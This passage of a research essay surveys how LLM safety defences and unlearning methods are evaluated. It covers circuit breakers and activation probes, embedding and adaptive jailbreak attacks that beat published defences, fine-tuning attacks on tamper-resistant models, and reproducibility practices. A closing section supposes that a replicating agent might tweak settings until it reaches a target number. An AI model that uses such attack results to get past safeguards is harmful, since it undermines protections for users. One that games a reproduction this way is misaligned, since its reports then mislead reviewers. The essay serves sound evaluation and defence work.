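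$$\mathcal{L}=c_s\,\max\!\big(0,\,\cos(\phi_0(x_s),\phi_\theta(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\|\phi_0(x_r)-\phi_\theta(x_r)\|$$

where $x_s$ is harmful text and $x_r$ is text on which the model should behave as before. RMU pushes activations towards one random vector. Circuit breakers instead turn the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, where the first term reaches zero. Training begins with all the weight on that term and gradually shifts until the two terms count equally.

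Over ten test settings, circuit breakers cut the average share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with almost no loss of general ability. An adversarially trained version of Mistral averaged 31.7%. It did better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack used in its training (7.8% versus 11.2%), and on requests in other languages (4.7% versus 7.3%), but worse in the other eight settings, usually by a wide margin.

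Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with a much simpler defence, a harmfulness probe. They trained this small classifier to recognise harmful answers from the unmodified model's activations, and stopped an answer as soon as the probe flagged a token. They set the probe's threshold so that it blocked about as many harmless requests as circuit breakers did. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

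| Model and test | No added defence | Linear probe | Small-network probe | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, average of five settings | 80.4 | 17.2 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| Mistral, embedding attack | 92.1 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama, average of five settings | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama, embedding attack | 80.4 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 |

(The paper gives 19.0 as the linear probe's average on Mistral, but its five results average 17.2.) The small-network probe achieved 96% of the circuit breakers' improvement on Mistral and 87% on Llama, and even the linear probe achieved 91% and 80%. The probes therefore provide most of the benefit on these tests without retraining the model.

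Zou and colleagues point out that the attackers did not know about the probe and did not try to evade it, so its scores are probably too good. Like the guardrails for unlearning, a probe protects a model only while it stays on the developer's servers. Circuit breakers are part of the weights, but showing that they survive fine-tuning would require the tamper tests described in the previous section.

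Zou and colleagues used an embedding attack, which works on input vectors instead of text, to stand in for a worst case, and called it unrealistically strong. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the test with an improved version of the attack, which succeeded every time, compared with the success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% first reported. The worst-case claim therefore fails, but the result doesn't show that ordinary text prompts get through. It also doesn't make circuit breakers worse than the alternatives, because the same attack succeeded against other models. The embedding rows in the table come from the weaker attack, so they are unreliable for the probes as well.

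### Jailbreak defences since 2025

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues warned in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that language-model research was repeating the history of image defences under harder conditions. An image has one right label, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes a human or another model, and these judges disagree. There is also no natural limit on how much an attacker may change a prompt.

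Sanity checks for attacks on image classifiers are harder to apply to language models. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool the classifier, so an attack that fails under those conditions must be faulty. Schwinn and colleagues noted that automated attacks on language models often failed even against undefended models, and that people still found better jailbreaks, so a failed automated attack was weak evidence that a defence worked. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that stronger adaptive attacks got past twelve recent language-model defences, most of which had shown very low attack success in their original evaluations.

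Simple probes have done well in newer work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared a linear probe on the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with separate language models trained to detect harmful exchanges. The probe let fewer attacks through than the smallest of these classifiers and almost matched one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. A probe reuses activations the protected model has already computed, so it adds very little computation. Combining probes with separate classifiers protected better than the classifiers alone and took less computation.

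The probe was simple, but its performance depended heavily on how the training loss weighted different tokens and on smoothing the scores over the answer. Researchers who use a probe as a baseline should tune both choices before concluding that a more complicated defence is better.

Comparisons between jailbreak defences also need equal conditions for the attacker. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that studies differ in what the attacker knows, how many queries are allowed and how results are selected, and it adopts five fairness rules to control for these differences. Some of its attacks are prewritten texts developed on other models. These give every defence the same test, but as with AutoAttack, a good score does not show that a defence would withstand an attack designed for it.

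### What applies to unlearning

Weak inner searches are also a problem for tamper resistance. TAR trains against simulated attacks, much as thermometer encoding was trained against a weak search, and Qi and colleagues broke TAR with a gentler learning-rate schedule than those the simulated attacks used. Early stopping also matters, because Yang and colleagues found that the balance between forgetting and retention improves and then worsens during unlearning. A fair comparison therefore has to let each method stop at its own best point, chosen on questions that the final test does not use.

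Fine-tuning attacks allow a sanity check that jailbreaks do not, because any working model should learn the right answers with enough training on them. If a fine-tuning attack with a large budget fails to recover the answers, the tester should suspect the attack's settings before crediting the defence.

A successful attack is stronger evidence of failure in adversarial robustness than in unlearning. One slightly altered image that gets the wrong label is enough to show that a classifier has failed. But when an unlearned model answers correctly after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have taught it the answer.

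Unlearning also has no standard attack limit like 8/255. Two fine-tuning attacks with the same number of steps can differ greatly in strength, so a single leaderboard score would not show which limit on the attacker a safeguard depends on.

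## What reviewers and laboratories can require

Because unlearning has no standard attack limit, a reviewer can't judge a score without knowing what the authors tested and how hard they tried. Reviewers rarely have time to rerun the experiments. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), reports that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions that year and that reviewers get only a few weeks. Reviewers can still ask questions, and the authors' answers would expose most of the problems described so far.

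### Six questions for a paper

| Question | A satisfactory answer | A sign of evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Which simple baseline did you run? | A named, cheap method that suits the claim, such as gradient difference, under the same test. If the claim is only about outputs, also a prompt or a filter. | The only baseline is gradient ascent, or its scores come from another paper. |
| How many settings did you try for each method? | The same number for each, with the ranges searched and the rule for choosing the best. | A long search for the new method and "recommended settings" for the others. |
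| How many times did you repeat the training? | Several separately trained starting models, with the spread between them. | Error bars that come from unlearning one model many times. |
| How does a model that never had the knowledge score? | A retrained reference, or a model that never saw the invented facts, takes every test. | Scores before and after an attack, with no control. |
| What can the defended model still do? | Scores for the same checkpoint that passed the forgetting test, including written answers and neighbouring subjects. | MMLU alone. |
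| Can others download what you tested? | The original and defended checkpoints, with version numbers, code and raw outputs. | Code without weights, or weights from a later training run. |

Testing a method against two baselines is safer than testing it against one. Even prize committees can miss a weak comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a paper on private training data that won an Outstanding Paper award in 2022 at ICML, another leading conference. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues then showed that the paper's method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline and that a standard older technique did better.

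### What the answers cost

On a small model, all this takes less than a day of computing. Suppose a paper compares NPO with gradient difference on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B. Yang and colleagues needed about 20 minutes for an NPO run and 10 for gradient difference, so trying 27 settings of each takes 810 minutes. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a starting model in about 10 minutes, so five starting models and five retrained references take 100 minutes. Unlearning each starting model once with both methods takes 150 minutes. The total is 1,060 minutes, or nearly 18 hours. This estimate is rough because the timings come from different studies, and it leaves out evaluation and any fees for a judge model.

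Tuning accounts for about three quarters of the total compute, at least on TOFU. Authors who cite a lack of compute for omitting extra seeds or a reference model are therefore leaving out steps that use less compute than tuning.

Repeated training is harder to require for large models. TAR took 7,442 minutes to train once in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so five training seeds would take almost 26 days. Nobody can retrain a modern language model from scratch for each paper. A reviewer can reasonably accept one trained model if the authors limit their claim to that checkpoint and repeat the attacks with several seeds. Testing unlearning on invented facts can partly substitute for comparison with a retrained model.

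Testing usefulness requires no training. Qi and colleagues ran seven general benchmarks and two sets of harmful requests five times on each TAR checkpoint. Releasing checkpoints requires little beyond storage, but releasing a model with hazardous knowledge needs more thought. If the original model is already public, a defended copy adds almost no danger, because anyone seeking the knowledge can use the original. If the original isn't public, the authors can give the weights to selected testers.

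### Limiting a claim to a tested threat

Qi and colleagues compare a well-stated security claim to the rating on a safe, which specifies the attacker's skill, tools and time. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover a burglar with other tools or more time.

A claim about an open-weight model should specify which changes an attacker may make, such as full fine-tuning, LoRA or pruning (deleting some of the weights). It should also specify the attacker's data and the maximum number of training steps or amount of computation.

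An overbroad claim would be "Our method makes open-weight models resistant to tampering." It covers every possible change to the weights, and nobody can test them all. A bounded version, with invented numbers, might read as follows:

"We attacked our released 8B checkpoint with full fine-tuning and LoRA, for up to 1,000 steps on up to 5,000 biology papers. The attackers knew how the defence worked and tried 40 settings with five seeds each. Accuracy on held-out questions never exceeded 35%. We did not test pruning or rescaling."

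The second claim is less impressive, but one attack within those limits that gets above 35% would refute it. Some claims are too vague to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a scheme for hiding private training images. Its creators called it private without defining privacy, so no attack could count as breaking it.

Authors can also abuse a limit by choosing it to include only the attacks their method survives. The main RepNoise tests covered a narrow range of learning rates, although the paper's stated threat model did not include that restriction. A claim that excludes LoRA would also be odd, because it assumes an attacker who ignores one of the least compute-intensive methods available. Reviewers should ask for a reason for each exclusion, and if the reason is that the defence fails there, the abstract should state that limitation.

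A burglar has to open every safe separately, but one person who removes a model's safeguard can publish the result for everyone, so fifteen minutes of resistance is worth much less for a model with public weights than for a safe. Bounded claims are most useful for weaker threats, such as a user who accidentally damages a safeguard while fine-tuning on harmless data. Qi and colleagues consider protection against such accidents real progress, provided the authors make clear that this is what they tested.

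### What laboratories can do before release

A laboratory can ask a team that did not build the safeguard to attack it before release. The two teams should agree beforehand on the attacker's budget and what result would count as failure. Otherwise the builders can decide afterwards that a successful attack was out of scope.

Testers need the model's weights because someone who can only send prompts can't fine-tune the model, suppress a pattern in its activations or rescale it. These tests revealed much of the hidden knowledge described earlier. Testers also need the original model to calculate the recovered share, and the forget and retain sets to look for contamination. Some useful tests take very little work. A second team could have caught the first TAR checkpoint's sensitivity to its prompt by rerunning the benchmark with one extra marker.

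This takes staff time and may delay a release. It also gives more people access to sensitive weights, so a laboratory may prefer to have outsiders work on its computers.

Laboratories should publish null results too, including those from new methods that failed to beat a baseline. Suppose 20 teams each test a useless method, and each has a 5% chance of seeing a gain by luck. The chance that at least one team sees a gain is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If only successful teams publish, readers will probably see one or two positive papers and none of the failures. A short note on each failed attempt would correct this and keep other researchers from repeating the work.

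### Claims that cannot be replayed

Public institutes have helped make evaluations easier to rerun. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs develop Inspect, a software framework with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The institute, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute also created Inspect Evals, a community collection of evaluations. Since May 2026, contributors have kept new evaluations in their own repositories and listed them in a shared register.

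But rerunning an evaluation doesn't always let you check an old claim. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to reconstruct past claims from the saved evidence for 124 evaluations in one version of Inspect Evals. They succeeded for only 14 (11%), because the other 110 lacked something essential.

Qin and Tong give reasons for 103 of those 110. In 47 cases, the evidence was not securely tied to the claim. Another 35 lacked the results needed to compare systems, 9 lacked a record of the judge's decisions, and 12 had other gaps, such as an unclear rule for missing data. They stress that these evaluations didn't fail as benchmarks and that the count describes only this version of the collection. It isn't an estimate for AI research in general or for unlearning papers.

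Even where the evidence had survived, the scoring rule could change the ranking. AgentDojo measures how often attacks on AI agents succeed. Under the published rule, Gemini 2.0 was safer than GPT-4o-mini, with 20.8% of attacks succeeding compared with 27.2%. Under a rule that took usefulness into account, the order reversed, with 32.0% for Gemini 2.0 and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.5 ranked safest under both rules. Qin and Tong classed the second rule as disputed, so the reversal does not show that the published ranking was wrong.

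Most comparisons were more stable. Across three evaluations chosen for close study, 13 of 15 previously settled comparisons between pairs of systems stayed the same when disputed scoring rules were allowed. On one of the three, however, no comparison stayed settled under a much wider set of rules. If a paper claims only that its method came first, that claim may therefore hold even when a change of rule alters the rest of the ranking.

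Authors can prevent most of these gaps by saving each model's answers, the judge's decisions and the exact scoring rule with the paper. This takes little effort, but nobody can recreate the original record later. A new run produces new answers, and if its score differs from the published one, the cause may be the model, the judge or the software.

### Where critiques appear

The oldest regular venue is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which Joelle Pineau launched at the ICLR conference in 2018. At first, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results, often as part of a university course. Since 2023, participants have submitted their reports to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews papers year-round.

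TMLR also awards a reproducibility certification, but it doesn't always mean that outsiders reran a paper's experiments. In May 2026, TMLR certified both a replication of a fairness method called FairDICE and a paper on POCO, which the title presents as an unlearning framework (TMLR, 2026). Readers should check who ran the experiments before treating the certification as independent confirmation.

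Schaeffer and colleagues proposed something broader, a conference track for refutations and critiques of all kinds, because a result can reproduce exactly while the paper's conclusion is still misleading. Conferences would link each critique to the paper it criticised, and that paper's authors would take part in the review. Critics would have to address a central claim and avoid criticising the people involved.

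They argued that the existing alternatives leave too many errors uncorrected. In one of their examples, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a standard one only because its developers had tuned the standard one badly. He thought the field wouldn't value a paper about this, so he reported it only on Twitter.

Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025. NeurIPS made several changes for 2026 that overlap with much of the proposal, although it doesn't credit the proposal in its announcements. The most direct was making MLRC an official track, which NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes as the first dedicated home for reproducibility research inside a major machine learning conference.

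The new track is narrower than the one proposed. NeurIPS describes it as an experiment in its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. TMLR must accept a paper first, and the paper appears in TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. The call does not provide for a formal link to the criticised paper or a special role for its authors. The track covers only reproductions of work published since 2025, which includes TAR's conference version but excludes RMU as published in 2024. The organisers planned to announce the accepted papers on 7 October 2026, for presentation in Sydney in December.

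NeurIPS also renamed its datasets track "Evaluations & Datasets". It invites audits and stress tests of earlier evaluations there, and a submission doesn't have to beat a baseline. The track would suit a paper showing that a WMDP score depends on the prompt. NeurIPS (2026) added a "Negative Results" category to the main track, with strict criteria. Reviewers must look for an explanation as well as a failed experiment, and the result has to contradict a common belief.

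### A forum exchange

Comments on research forums are quicker than any of these routes. One useful exchange followed a post about selective unlearning, a method that changes a weight only when the unlearning gradient and the retain-set gradient have the same sign. It aims to avoid damaging the model, so that less needs repair afterwards. The post reported a 40% improvement over TAR and listed the methods that had failed.

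Fabien Roger, Deeb's co-author on the relearning test, welcomed the list. He asked for curves showing accuracy throughout relearning, because readers can't tell from a single final score whether the attack stopped too early. He also doubted one comparison, because the rival technique had damaged the model's performance on retained text so badly that the model would have been useless. Roger thought better settings could have avoided most of this damage.

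The post's author agreed that the plot might mislead readers and that a lower learning rate would have reduced the damage, though training would have taken much longer. The author suggested a more limited claim, that the new technique achieved the same unlearning with the same damage but less computation. The author also said the next paper would include relearning curves and use Roger's kind of test.

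The author and Roger also discussed the right baseline. The author hoped to remove bad tendencies, such as deceptiveness, as well as facts. Roger replied that a developer who can recognise bad behaviour can penalise it during ordinary reinforcement learning, and that he would need to see large gains over that. The author pointed out that gradient ascent is nearly the same as a negative reward, so better unlearning methods might improve the baseline too.

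Roger's comments covered tuning, the strength of the attack and the choice of baseline, and they led the author to offer a narrower claim. But no editor checked his comments or the author's replies, and someone who reads only the paper may never see the discussion.

### Objections to stricter checks

Critics can make the same mistakes as the people they criticise. They know the new method less well than its inventors do, so they may tune it badly and then report that it fails. Schaeffer and colleagues describe critics who claimed that an image defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was not adversarially robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims.

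The remedy is to hold critics to the same checklist, after they have reproduced the original number. Asking the original authors also helps. Qi and colleagues checked their versions of RepNoise and TAR with the methods' developers. Authors may be slow to reply or may never accept a criticism, so critics should have to show that they asked but shouldn't need the authors' permission to publish.

Another objection is that critics have their own reason to exaggerate, because failures make better stories than confirmations. The evidence for this is mixed. A 2021 paper that questioned years of progress in reinforcement learning won an award, but a critique of a famous paper on adversarial examples has only 2% as many citations as the original. NeurIPS may strengthen the incentive by requiring results in its category for negative results to be surprising. MLRC counters it by accepting careful confirmations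 on the same terms as failures, and reviewers elsewhere could do the same.

The objection about money is harder to answer, because strict requirements could shut out small groups, especially if reviewers demand large models and many seeds. The calculation for TOFU shows that a small group can meet every requirement on a small model, and the group can limit its claim to models of that size. Shared checkpoints also reduce the expense. Rosati and colleagues were able to compare relearning in filtered and unfiltered models because the *Deep Ignorance* project had already paid to train both. Well-funded laboratories that release such pairs give other groups a control they could not afford to train themselves.

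### AI agents as replicators

AI agents that write and run code could also reduce the money and time that replication takes. The 2026 MLRC track invites replications done with AI and studies of how well such tools work. A workshop's *Call For Papers* includes a "Vibe Coding Reproducibility challenge", named after the practice of having an AI write code from plain-language instructions. Neither call includes measurements of how much agents save.

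The savings would probably come from labour. Only about a quarter of the image-unlearning papers in the *MUBox* survey had both code and full instructions, and an agent could do much of the work of installing old software and repairing scripts. The agent would not shorten the 18 hours of training in the TOFU example. If agents make it easy to start more runs, total spending on computing could even rise.

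Agents would also need supervision where human replicators have trouble. An agent told to reproduce a number might keep changing settings until it gets that number, which is another form of unequal tuning. A complete log of its attempts would let a reviewer count them. An agent can only produce new answers or judge's decisions where the originals are missing, as they are in many of the evaluations that Qin and Tong examined.
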